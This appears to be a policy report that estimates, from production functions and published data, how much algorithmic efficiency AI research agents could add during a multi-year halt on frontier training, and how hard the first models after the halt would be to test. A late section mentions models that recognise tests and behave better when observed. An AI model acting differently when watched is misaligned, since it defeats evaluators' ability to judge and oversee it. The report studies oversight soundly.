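The return can be estimated from two growth rates. If efficiency grows steadily, the extra effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and it follows that

λ/β = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

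Cunningham and colleagues use the older estimate that efficiency triples every year. Research staff and chips have both grown roughly threefold a year, so they estimate that effort triples too, which makes the return about 1. They had no figures for how much companies spend on running agents for research and assumed it was still a small part of the total. If it was already large, effort was growing faster than threefold and the return is below 1. If efficiency instead rises tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, the return is about 2.

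Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reach higher figures in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They use Epoch AI's estimates of how many times efficiency doubles each time the total research ever done on a problem doubles. The central estimate for computer vision is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson also allow for improvements these estimates miss, such as better post-training, and their best guess is 1 to 4.

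Most of the gap comes from different definitions of effort. Epoch AI used the number of researchers in the field, but those researchers also had more compute every year, so some of the progress Epoch AI credits to them may have come from larger experiments. Eth and Davidson recognise this and lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where the amount of hardware stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues count experimental compute as part of effort, so their estimate falls inside that range. Applying the higher range to a halt while also counting growing numbers of chips as extra effort would count the chips twice.

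The effect of a short halt also depends on λ and β separately. If both are 0.5, the return is still 1, but ten times the effort raises efficiency 7.5-fold in a year instead of 12-fold. The best direct evidence on β comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error in the least time on eight H100 chips. Contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. METR (2026) estimated that a 1% gain required about as much labour when training took a minute and a half as when it took three minutes. This implies that β is close to 0, in which case ideas hardly get harder to find and the naive 59,000-fold calculation would be right. But the result covers only one doubling of speed, and METR doubts that it would hold over a wider range. It also rests on interviews with two contestants and on an AI model's rough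 estimates of the hours spent on each piece of code.

### How much faster research goes today

Workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them have risen quickly. A METR survey of technical workers in early 2026 found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a survey of Anthropic staff using the model Claude Mythos Preview found gains of about 4 times. Cunningham and colleagues, who cite both surveys, consider the second figure very likely too high. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model told METR in November that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

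People judge such things badly, and typing code faster may not speed up the research as a whole. Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of the work its models do. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the company sampled about 15,000 research tasks from its internal July records. Claude investigated how staff had carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude graded the AI's role from no involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it did none of it entirely on its own.

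Anthropic's index measures only the share of tasks Claude performs, not how much faster research goes. If Claude finished the 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. If Claude made 90% of the work four times as fast and the rest didn't change, research would go about three times as fast. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) writes that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

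OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues note. A share can't exceed 100%, so it started at 1% or less and may still be small. The growth suggests that OpenAI values the agents highly, because it could have used those chips for experiments, but it doesn't show how much the agents discovered.

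METR's November report is the best evidence so far because it measures results. It found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. The Indian Express gives the estimate as 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributes most of it to AI.

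The production function gives a rough idea of how much extra effort it would take to make overall progress 1.9 times as fast. Earlier estimates credit algorithms with a little over half of frontier progress, so if compute contributed as much as before, algorithms must have improved about 2.6 times as fast. Efficiency that used to triple in a year would then have risen about 18-fold. That takes 2.6 times the usual effort if ideas don't get harder to find, but almost nine times, averaged over the year, if λ and β are both 1. A measured doubling of progress is therefore compatible with large gains in researchers' productivity, though it doesn't confirm the 12-fold figure.

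Outsiders can't check the result closely because Anthropic withheld many of the details. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that the report matched many of his conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He also noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

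### Agents working alone

During a halt, a company might run far more agents than its researchers could supervise, so the speedup would depend partly on what agents can achieve by themselves. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun and proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person make equal progress. The agent is better value below that budget, and the person is better value above it.

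METR estimated from interviews and a study of past contributions that a 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. People put about 1,650 hours of work into the contest in total, worth roughly $250,000. METR then gave six AI models up to five days and $10,000 each, including the cost of running experiments, to improve on a record from March 2026.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but it disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, making training about 1.5% faster, while GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. The contest's maintainer said he would have accepted about 70% of their ideas, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried around 650 variants, most of which changed the same few settings. METR concluded that agents working alone had so far had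 little effect on progress in the contest.

The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. If people could get a 1% speedup for $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would fall from $3,300 to $120, and at $10,000 it would rise to $14,400. The test also leaves out people working with agents, which is how companies mostly use them. The starting record already contained some improvements that agents had found, so there may have been fewer easy ones left. The Decoder points out that METR didn't test the newest models of the time, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, the contest is a fairly favourable setting for agents, because they could measure success exactly and check an idea in a couple of minutes, whereas testing a change to a frontier model can cost millions of dollars.

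### Picking the low apples

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why agents can improve on the best human work and then quickly run out of ideas. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, though slowly. Agents pick faster but can't reach above a certain height. In slightly simplified notation, the share of apples left on the tree is

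h × e^(−p·x − q·y) + (1 − h) × e^(−p·x)

where h is the share of apples within the agents' reach, x and y are the amounts spent on people and agents, and p and q are the rates at which they find apples. Both people and agents reduce the first term, but only people reduce the second. If agents can reach 60% of the apples and nobody else is picking, 40% will stay on the tree however many agents the company runs.

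One agent may therefore do as much as a person does in a week, but two agents will not do as much as two people. Cunningham and Shetty roughly estimate that in March 2026 an agent could improve a well-studied algorithm as much as a professional could in a week to a month. Their examples mostly fit this pattern. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to a small training program over two days. It kept around 20, which together made training about 11% faster, but he didn't consider them novel research. By contrast, a single human invention in the NanoGPT contest, an optimizer called Muon, cut training time by 21%. Developers have since used Muon to train models with hundreds of billions of weights.

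In the production function, more agents always produce more discoveries, whereas in the apple-picking model each new generation of agents brings a one-time gain, after which progress returns to the pace that people can sustain. Normally a stronger model arrives within months and can make discoveries that the previous one couldn't, so progress looks smooth. During a halt, agents would make the discoveries that the last model was capable of, and after that the company would depend on its human researchers again.

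Progress probably wouldn't slow down that sharply. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that their equation leaves out the new work that human discoveries can open up for agents. Developers would also keep improving the software that gives agents their tools and organises their work, and researchers would get better at working with agents. In METR's tests, the two best models were still making small gains after spending thousands of dollars, and each doubling of spending brought a roughly equal gain.

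### Research with frozen models

During a halt, the number of research agents can grow with the supply of chips, while their quality stays close to that of the last model trained before it. That model may be better than any the public has seen. Anthropic's recent acceleration came from three internal models that finished training between July and October 2026 and were still unreleased when METR published its report.

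Cunningham and colleagues suggest a way to compare the two:

effective AI labour = K × C^γ

K is the compute used to run the agents, C is their capability, and γ sets how many extra agents a better model is worth. When C is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), older estimates imply that γ is between about 0.15 and 0.3, so one extra ECI point is worth 16% to 35% more agents. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. By this measure, switching to the newer model is worth as much as running 11 to 120 times as many copies of the older one.

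The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, so in little more than a year, better models added more research labour than extra chips could have. A halt would remove the larger source of growth. The exchange rate between the number of agents and their capability is uncertain, because it combines two estimates that used different tasks and different generations of models. It may also overstate the value of running more agents, since in the apple-picking model no number of weak agents can do what only a stronger one can.

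Companies could still increase the number of agents faster than the number of chips by making the models more efficient. Eth and Davidson illustrate how this could lead to runaway progress by imagining one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Each time efficiency doubles, the same hardware can run twice as many copies of it. If the first doubling takes two papers and each later doubling takes three times as many as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If each later doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, so progress accelerates.

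A halt wouldn't interrupt that loop, because the loop needs no new training run. But the illustration assumes AI systems that can do every part of a researcher's job. Today's agents can't, and a halt would keep them at the level they had reached when it began. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues conclude from the NanoGPT results that the loop is currently weak, because spending more on running agents soon adds little.

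### If permitted training improves the agents

If a halt capped training runs at about the size of the last frontier runs, agents might still improve somewhat, because better algorithms would produce better agents, which would find more algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong this loop would have to be to sustain itself while training compute stays fixed.

Multiplying effective compute by about 2.7 has historically raised a model's ECI score by around 6.5 points, so one more point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency rises in proportion to research effort (a return of 1), that takes about 15% more research effort. If a model that scores one point higher makes research at least 15% more productive, that gain is enough to produce the next point, and progress can accelerate without more people or chips. By this calculation, Opus 4.8, which scores one point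 higher than Opus 4.7, would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how much each ECI point has added to the gain from using AI in engineering. Early in 2025, studies had found no clear gain. Sixteen points later, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, or about 9% per point. The same calculation for METR's survey gives only 2% to 4%. Cunningham and colleagues consider 9% generous, because it relies on the fourfold figure and because engineers' work is only part of research. They also say the gain per point has probably been rising, so a past average may understate what the latest models add.

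Taken at face value, the reported doubling of productivity between Claude Mythos 5 and Anthropic's newest internal model would already exceed the threshold if the newer model scores less than about 4.5 points higher. But their formula for AI labour suggests that the threshold is still some way off. If γ is at most 0.3 and companies divide their spending sensibly, a company would need to spend at least half its research budget on running agents to reach 15%.

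Whether the agents keep improving matters after a few years. Suppose that λ and β are both 1, that efficiency starts out growing at a rate that would triple it in a year, and that the number of researchers and chips stays the same. If the agents never improve, efficiency rises about 3.2-fold in two years. If permitted training improves them and each ECI point adds 9% to research effort, efficiency rises about 4.7-fold. At the threshold of 15% per point, it rises ninefold, and above that its growth accelerates.

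These figures assume that developers can use each improvement immediately and that algorithms help equally at every training size. According to Forethought, training a new frontier model takes about three months, which delays every round of the loop. If many new methods work well only in larger runs, models trained at the limit will improve more slowly than estimated here. If the limit were lower, say a tenth of the size of the last frontier run, developers would need a tenfold gain in efficiency to match the agents they already had, which would take about two years at threefold a year. Until then, permitted training would add little unless developers could use small runs to improve existing models.

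### What could hold the agents back

The Indian Express quotes METR as finding no evidence of significant bottlenecks at Anthropic that would prevent further progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. This matters because critics often say agents can run experiments but can't choose good ones. In August 2025, experts gave a median probability of 20% that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. Anthropic's recent progress makes those numbers look low, though it concerns benchmark scores at one company.

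Those observations come from a company that kept training larger models. A bottleneck that new models normally remove could become serious during a halt. If agents can't tell which ideas are promising, a company would normally wait for a better model, but during a halt its researchers would have to make those judgements for years. Experimental compute could also limit the agents, especially if they need experiments near the size of frontier runs.

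Agents may also speed up only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues describe training as a combination of several algorithms and suppose AI is good at improving just one of them. If two parts of training each use half the compute and agents make one a thousand times as efficient, overall efficiency only roughly doubles. They expect such cases to produce growth spurts, which end when the part that agents can't improve accounts for nearly all the compute still needed.

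Agents do best at research where ideas are easy to check. A company can easily see whether a finished model runs faster, or whether a new prompt or a better tool improves its answers. It is much harder to tell whether a new network design will work in a frontier run, and nobody could test that during a halt. Cunningham and Shetty compare pretraining to a tree with most of its apples near the top, where they are hard to reach, and Cunningham and colleagues similarly expect agents to help more with running models than with designing them. A company's agents might therefore spend much of a halt making existing models cheaper to run and more useful. Customers would benefit straight away, and the company could afford to run more agents, but making models cheaper to run doesn't raise training efficiency, so much of that work would add nothing directly to the algorithm factor.

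## A worked estimate for a three-year halt

Suppose large training runs stop for three years while research continues, and a developer may then start a run of any size. This estimate is the report's own arithmetic from published rates, not a forecast. Before the halt, algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which makes the return to research effort 1, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate. The exponent λ, which sets how strongly discovery responds to effort, and the exponent β, which sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, are both 1.

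### What research alone would add

With these values, the research production function reduces to a short sum:

efficiency gain = 1 + 1.1 × years of work at the starting pace

The continuous growth rate of 1.1 per year triples efficiency in a year. A year at ten times the starting effort counts as ten years of work at the starting level.

If effort stays at its starting level, the halt includes three years of work and efficiency rises 4.3-fold. If effort keeps tripling every year, the halt includes the equivalent of almost 24 years of work at the starting level, and efficiency rises 27-fold, continuing its old trend. In the other two paths, research agents multiply effort by ten on the first day.

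| Research effort during the halt | Years of work at the starting pace | Efficiency gain if λ = β = 1 | Efficiency gain if λ = β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at its starting level | 3 | 4.3-fold | 7-fold |
| Keeps tripling every year | 24 | 27-fold | 27-fold |
| Rises tenfold at once, then stays level | 30 | 34-fold | 39-fold |
| Rises tenfold at once and keeps tripling every year | 237 | 261-fold | 204-fold |

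A tenfold rise in effort with no growth afterwards is worth only slightly more than three years of ordinary growth. A very large algorithm factor therefore requires agents to raise effort sharply and effort to keep growing for years afterwards.

The tenfold increase applies to research effort, and applying it to the growth rate instead is a common mistake. That would give 30 years of tripling in three years, or a gain of about 2 × 10^14. The formula gives that answer only if β is zero. If it were, the growth rate of efficiency should have tripled every year when companies tripled their effort every year, but it has been fairly steady, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

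Setting both exponents to 0.5 keeps the return at 1 and shows which results depend on the exponents' individual values. The 27-fold gain doesn't change, because any pair of exponents with a return of 1 has to reproduce the trend. A tenfold rise in effort now speeds up discovery only about 3.2-fold, but the difficulty of finding new ideas also rises more slowly, so the two effects nearly cancel over three years. The gain with level effort changes most, from 4.3-fold to 7-fold.

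The length of the halt matters much less if effort stays level. After six years, efficiency would have risen 7.6-fold, compared with 729-fold if effort had kept tripling every year. If effort instead rose tenfold at the start and then stayed level, efficiency would rise 12-fold in the first year but only about 1.5-fold in the third.

A tenfold rise in research effort is a generous assumption for today's agents. Research effort combines labour with experimental compute, so making labour more productive raises total effort by a smaller factor. Cunningham and colleagues weight each input by its share of spending, and cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing frontier models. Whitfill and colleagues use a weight of about two-thirds for labour at OpenAI. If Anthropic's staff really were 12 times as productive with AI, as they told METR, the company's total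 research effort would be about 2.3 times as high with the lower weight and 5.3 times with the higher one. Three years at those levels would raise efficiency about 9-fold or 18-fold. Raising research effort tenfold through labour alone would take about 31 times the labour with the higher weight, or 1,000 times with the lower.

The rise in effort might not last either. In the apple-picking model, agents use up the ideas within their reach. If agents raised effort tenfold for six months and effort then returned to its starting level, efficiency would rise about 9-fold over the three years.

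### If the trend is faster

If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, the 27 in the calculation becomes 1,000, and the return to research effort changes too. If effort was tripling every year while efficiency rose tenfold, the return was about 2.1 instead of 1, meaning that research responds more strongly to effort.

With λ still at 1, each gain in the table is then raised to the power of 2.1. Level effort gives a 21-fold gain instead of 4.3-fold, a tenfold rise gives about 1,600-fold, and a tenfold rise with continued growth gives about 116,000-fold. The highest result is now more than 5,000 times the lowest, up from about 60 times.

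Efficiency in small runs has grown about 1.5-fold a year, according to the MIT research on scale. If that rate applied throughout the halt, the same rule would give a return of only 0.37, and the four gains would lie between 1.7-fold and 8-fold.

### What chips would add

If the stock of chips available for training kept growing 3.3-fold a year throughout the halt, it would be 36 times as large at the end. A developer that used the same share of its chips as before could run a training job 36 times the size of its last one.

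More recent data suggest a lower figure. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a rise of roughly sixfold in 2023. The total stock of computing power can grow faster than sales for a while, and in 2025 it tripled. But if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will approach that rate, and three years at that rate would multiply the stock about 16-fold.

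Long construction times could reduce the jump further. Epoch AI guesses that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time it takes to plan and build. If compute would otherwise grow 3.3-fold a year, this delay would stretch a 36-fold expansion from three years to more than four and a half, and compute would grow only about 11-fold in three years.

The world's stock is also an imperfect guide to one company's supply. OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, partly because it was taking a larger share of the total. That pace would give 64-fold growth over three years. A training run also needs chips that work closely together. The largest single AI data centre has doubled in computing power every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, which would give about 35-fold growth over three years and supports the higher figure.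 But companies might have little reason to build such sites during a halt, because they can serve customers from smaller ones.

Better algorithms and more chips are separate sources of the jump, and a policy can affect one without the other:

- Suppose authorities kept the first new run to the size of the last old one. The jump would be the algorithm factor alone, between 4.3-fold and 261-fold.
- Suppose a ban on research held efficiency at its old level, but chipmaking continued. The jump would be the training-compute factor alone, perhaps 16-fold to 36-fold.
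- If neither restriction applied, the factors would multiply. With research on its old trend, the jump would be about 420-fold with 16 times the compute and 970-fold with 36 times.

Both factors also depend on the chip supply. More chips allow more experiments, so research effort could hardly keep tripling if the chip supply stopped growing. Research effort could more easily stay level while the chip supply grew, for example if compute quotas like those the AI Futures Project proposes sent most of the new chips to customers.

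### From effective compute to capability

A 970-fold jump doesn't mean a model 970 times as capable. The historical slope, about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, gives

ECI gain = 6.5 × ln(jump)

| Research effort during the halt | Algorithms alone | With 16 times the training compute | With 36 times the training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
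| Stays at its starting level | 4.3-fold, 9 points | 67-fold, 27 points | 154-fold, 33 points |
| Keeps tripling every year | 27-fold, 21 points | 420-fold, 39 points | 970-fold, 45 points |
| Rises tenfold at once, then stays level | 34-fold, 23 points | 530-fold, 41 points | 1,220-fold, 46 points |
| Rises tenfold at once and keeps tripling every year | 261-fold, 36 points | 4,100-fold, 54 points | 9,400-fold, 59 points |

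The largest jump here is more than 2,000 times the smallest, but because of the logarithm it adds only about six times as many points.

ECI is a linear scale with arbitrary units. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a 20-point gain is the gap between a leading model from June 2024 and one from August 2025. The best score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. In the ten months between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, it rose at a rate closer to 15 points a year.

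These gains came in small steps. Epoch AI lists 13 reasoning models that each set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026. The largest step between records was six points, from o1-mini to o1, and the average was about two. Even the mildest case in the table, with constant research effort and a first run no larger than the last one before the halt, produces a nine-point step.

### Compared with three years without a halt

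Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Three more years at that pace would multiply it by 125. With efficiency rising 27-fold, effective compute would be about 3,400 times as high. A developer whose halt ends in a 970-fold jump would therefore have about 29% of the effective compute it would have had without the halt.

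The difference arises because training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. Developers achieved this partly by using a larger share of their chips for each run. A company that came out of a halt with 36 times the chips could also increase the share, and if it gave its first run three and a half times the old share, that run would be as large as if there had been no halt.

The comparison understates how much a halt would slow research, because it assumes that research effort would grow equally fast with or without one. Without a halt, each new model would make the agents better. If research effort stayed level during the halt but would otherwise have tripled every year, the developer would end the halt with less than a twentieth of the effective compute it would have had without one.

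The slope fits the uninterrupted path only moderately well. By the formula, a 3,400-fold rise in effective compute should add about 53 ECI points, but three years at the recent trend would add only 42. Either effective compute grows more slowly than these figures suggest, or each 2.7-fold increase in it adds less than 6.5 points.

### Why the slope may not hold

The slope may be lower than 6.5. Researchers got that figure by comparing many models from different years, so it includes some gains that came from better algorithms rather than more compute.

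Ho and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the slope within single model families. They use the raw scale from which Epoch AI derives ECI, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The two models are 20 points apart on ECI, so one raw unit is worth about 24 points. Their average slope of 0.168 is therefore about 4 ECI points, and the slopes for the three Llama families range from about 3 to 5. With a slope of 4 points, the 36-fold increase in training compute adds 14 points instead of 23.

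The points that come from algorithms hardly change, however. Ho and colleagues found a lower slope and, partly because of it, faster algorithmic progress of sixfold a year. Three years of sixfold progress with a slope of 4 points gives about 21 points, the same as three years of threefold progress with a slope of 6.5. Their direct estimate of the gain from algorithms with compute held fixed, 0.3 raw units a year, also gives about 21 points over three years, with a range from 7 to 36. The results also agree in the other cases. A sixfold trend implies a higher return to research effort, which offsets the lower slope almost exactly, so the gain if research effort stays level is still about nine points.

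Combining the faster rate from one study with the steeper slope from another is a mistake. Algorithmic progress of tenfold a year for three years, with a slope of 6.5 points, would add 45 points, more than frontier models have recently gained in three years from algorithms and compute together.

The slope may also decline as runs get larger. Meta trained the three main sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so compute grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights. From the 8-billion-weight model to the 70-billion one, the ECI score rose from 115 to 125, or nearly 5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. From 70 billion to 405 billion it rose to 129, or about 2 points per unit. The scores have wide error margins, especially for the smallest model. Whitfill and colleagues offer another explanation, that a larger model needs more text to make good use of its size. When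 they adjusted for this, the relation between compute and time horizon became straighter, though some levelling off remained.

A slight bend in the trend can have a large effect far beyond the data. Whitfill and colleagues forecast how much a slowdown in OpenAI's compute growth would delay particular time horizons. The forecast delay for a one-week horizon was two years with a constant slope and seven years when the slope fell with scale. Such a bend would shrink the capability gain from a 970-fold jump much more than the gain from a sixfold one.

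Some progress doesn't follow training compute. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it scores 12 points higher on ECI. OpenAI got much of that gain from post-training, and it could return to larger runs for its next model once it learned to use more compute productively there. A straight line through past models mixes periods when companies relied on scale with periods when they relied on new methods.

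The jump is even more uncertain when expressed as the length of tasks that a model can complete. When Epoch AI introduced the index, 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so 45 points would make the horizon about 500 times as long. Whitfill and colleagues found that doubling effective compute lengthens the horizon by 37%, so a 970-fold jump in effective compute would make it only 23 times as long. They measured this in models without reasoning training, which may partly explain the gap. The two estimates differ so much that a forecast of task length after a halt would mean very little.

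### If algorithms need scale to pay off

These figures all assume that an efficiency gain works equally well for training runs of any size. In the extreme scale-dependent model, min(A, T) × T, a better algorithm helps only as far as training compute has grown to match it. Suppose algorithms and training compute are balanced when the halt begins.

If training compute grows 36-fold, only the 261-fold case changes, because the algorithm factor in the other three is below 36. The first run could use only 36-fold of the 261-fold gain, so the jump would be about 1,300-fold instead of 9,400-fold. If compute grew 16-fold, the run could not use all of even the ordinary 27-fold gain, and the jump would be about 240-fold instead of 420-fold. If the first run were no larger than the last one before the halt, there would be no jump, whatever researchers had found.

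In this model, the chip supply limits how much damage or benefit research agents could do during a halt. The model also makes the conversion to ECI less certain. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if gains depend on scale, data on compute and capability can be used to estimate the effect of more compute, but not the effect of better algorithms.

### Gains that arrive before the resumption

Some of what researchers learned during a halt would reach users before it ended. Developers could give existing models better tools, let them do more computation on each question, make them cheaper to run and, if the limit counts each training run separately, train them further. These improvements would already be in use when frontier training resumed, so they shouldn't count towards the jump.

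Training an existing model further can produce substantial gains. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 this way from V3, and released it less than a month after V3. Epoch AI scores V3 at 133 and R1 at almost 140. The record among non-reasoning models rose about 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025, while reasoning models have raised the overall record 14 points a year since September 2024. The difference suggests that much recent progress comes from methods a developer could apply to an old model. But the two rates cover different periods, and non-reasoning models improved nearly as fast in the five months to February 2025, gaining about 5 points.

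Post-training gains can arrive before frontier training resumes, so a threefold annual rate, which mostly reflects pretraining, fits the jump better than a tenfold rate that includes post-training. But if the halt capped each model's total training compute, including post-training, developers couldn't apply new post-training methods to models already at the cap. Those gains would come only after the halt and add to the jump.

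The height of the limit matters in the same way. Suppose the limit equals the size of the last frontier run, research stays on its old trend, and gains don't depend on scale. Developers could then train models with 27 times the old effective compute before the halt ended, and people would have seen about 21 of the 45 points by then. The first run at full size would bring the remaining 23 or so at once. If the limit were a tenth of the last frontier run, the best permitted models would have only 2.7 times the old effective compute after three years, and the first run at full size would bring about 38 points at once.

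If gains depended strongly on scale, a high compute limit wouldn't spread them out over time, because developers would see little benefit from better algorithms until they could use more compute.

### A check against short halts

As expected, the same arithmetic gives small gains for the pauses of 2026. In six weeks, the length of Anthropic's delay, efficiency rises about 1.13-fold if it grows threefold a year, 1.3-fold if it grows tenfold, and 1.6-fold if it grows 60-fold, MIRI's highest catch-up estimate. With the 6.5-point slope, these are gains of about 1, 2 and 3 points.

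A single model's score is too uncertain to distinguish between these rates. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from about 159 to 166. Adding six weeks of growth in chips, about 1.15-fold, wouldn't make the rates much easier to distinguish. We therefore can't tell from the first models after the 2026 pauses whether a long halt would end in a large jump, and an unremarkable result wouldn't be evidence against one.

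The exponents matter more for a halt this short than for a three-year one. If agents had made effort ten times as high, six weeks would raise efficiency 2.3-fold with both exponents at 1, but only 1.4-fold with both at 0.5. With the lower exponents, extra effort helps less, and six weeks is too short for the slower rise in the difficulty of finding ideas to make up for it.

A halt of about five months would be more informative. With efficiency tripling and chips growing 3.3-fold a year, the first model trained afterwards would use about 2.5 times the old effective compute and score about six points higher, which would equal the largest step between successive record-holders since reasoning models appeared.

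### Which inputs matter most

The table shows how much the estimate changes when one input varies and the others stay at their middle values. Those values are research on its old trend, 36 times the training compute and a slope of 6.5.

| Input | Range | Highest jump ÷ lowest jump | Difference in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort during the halt | Level, to tenfold and tripling every year | 61 | 27 |
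| Annual trend in algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold to 10-fold | 37 | 23, but much less if a lower slope goes with the faster trend |
| Training compute in the first run | Unchanged to 36-fold | 36 | 23 |
| ECI slope | 4 to 6.5 points | 1 | 17 |
| Annual growth of the chip stock | 2.5-fold to 3.3-fold | 2.3 | 5 |
| λ and β, with the return fixed at 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 1.6 at most | 3 |

Research effort comes first, and it is also the input with the least evidence, because nobody has watched research agents work for years without a better model replacing them. How much it matters depends on the trend. If the trend is tenfold a year, the results for level effort and for a tenfold rise with continued growth differ by a factor of about 5,500.

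Governments could control the training compute of the first run after the halt more directly than any other input, since inspectors can count chips and officials can set a limit. Holding that run to the pre-halt size would lower every case in the scenario table by about 23 points, as much as the difference between assuming a threefold and a tenfold trend.

Refining the production function would improve the estimate only slightly. With the return held fixed, changing λ from 0.5 to 1 would move the result by a few points. The return matters much more, and estimating it better requires companies to disclose how fast their research effort is growing and how much of their budget goes to agents.

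## Testing and overseeing the first models after the halt

In the middle case of the three-year estimate, research stays on its old trend, the first run uses 36 times the old compute, and the new model scores about 45 ECI points higher than the last one before the halt. That gap is more than seven times the largest recent step between record-holders, and developers have never had to test a model across one so large.

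### Why a jump is harder to test

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it behaves as they intended and whether it can do dangerous things, such as break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon. When a new model is only slightly more capable than the previous one, much of the evidence comes from the previous model. Many people have used it and testers know its faults, so they can concentrate on what is new. If the old model always fails at the second stage of a cyberattack, a slightly better one probably won't carry out the whole attack. This inference becomes less reliable as the gap in capability grows.

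Dangerous abilities can also appear suddenly even when a model's skills improve smoothly. Suppose an attack takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed about 0.5% of the time. At 93% per step it succeeds about 3% of the time, at 96% about 13%, and at 99% about 60%. A developer that trained all four models would see the danger growing and could add safeguards, but one that went straight from the first to the last would find out only if its testers happened to try that attack.

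Tests written before the halt may be too easy for the first model after it. METR's time-horizon tasks had already reached their limit in 2026. In May, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and said measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In June, it said its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol weren't robust. The method needs both tasks that a model completes and tasks that it fails, so it can give only a lower bound for a model that completes nearly everything.

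A halt would give testers years to write longer tasks, but they would have only the old models to try them on. When every model fails a task, testers can't easily tell whether the task is hard or its instructions or scoring are faulty. Skilled people can attempt it, but that gets expensive when a task takes a person a month.

Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that the leading models could tell test transcripts from ordinary use much better than chance, though less reliably than people could. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Testers could use the halt to make their tests more realistic, but they would have only old models to check them against, and a much stronger model might notice clues that the old ones missed.

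### Testing at fixed multiples of effective compute

Some developers have tried to keep the gap between tests small by tying tests to effective compute in their safety frameworks, which set out what a company will test and what precautions it will take. Anthropic's policy of September 2023 called for new tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and its 2024 revision kept that figure. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 set the interval at twofold, and Google DeepMind's, from May 2024, aimed for sixfold. All three companies have since revised their frameworks, and Anthropic rewrote its policy comprehensively in February 2026. The multiples are therefore best read as early judgements of how large a gap is prudent, and the frameworks would probably go through several more versions during a halt of several years.

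*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes something similar for a single national project. Passing certain compute thresholds would trigger reports, and the developers would have to make a positive case that it was safe to continue before each new stage. A board given legal authority by Congress could refuse permission to train a new model.

The number of intervals in a jump is a ratio of logarithms:

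number of fourfold steps = ln(jump) ÷ ln(4)

| Jump after three years | Twofold steps | Fourfold steps | Sixfold steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27-fold (old research trend, same compute) | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 261-fold (agents raise effort tenfold and it keeps tripling, same compute) | 8.0 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
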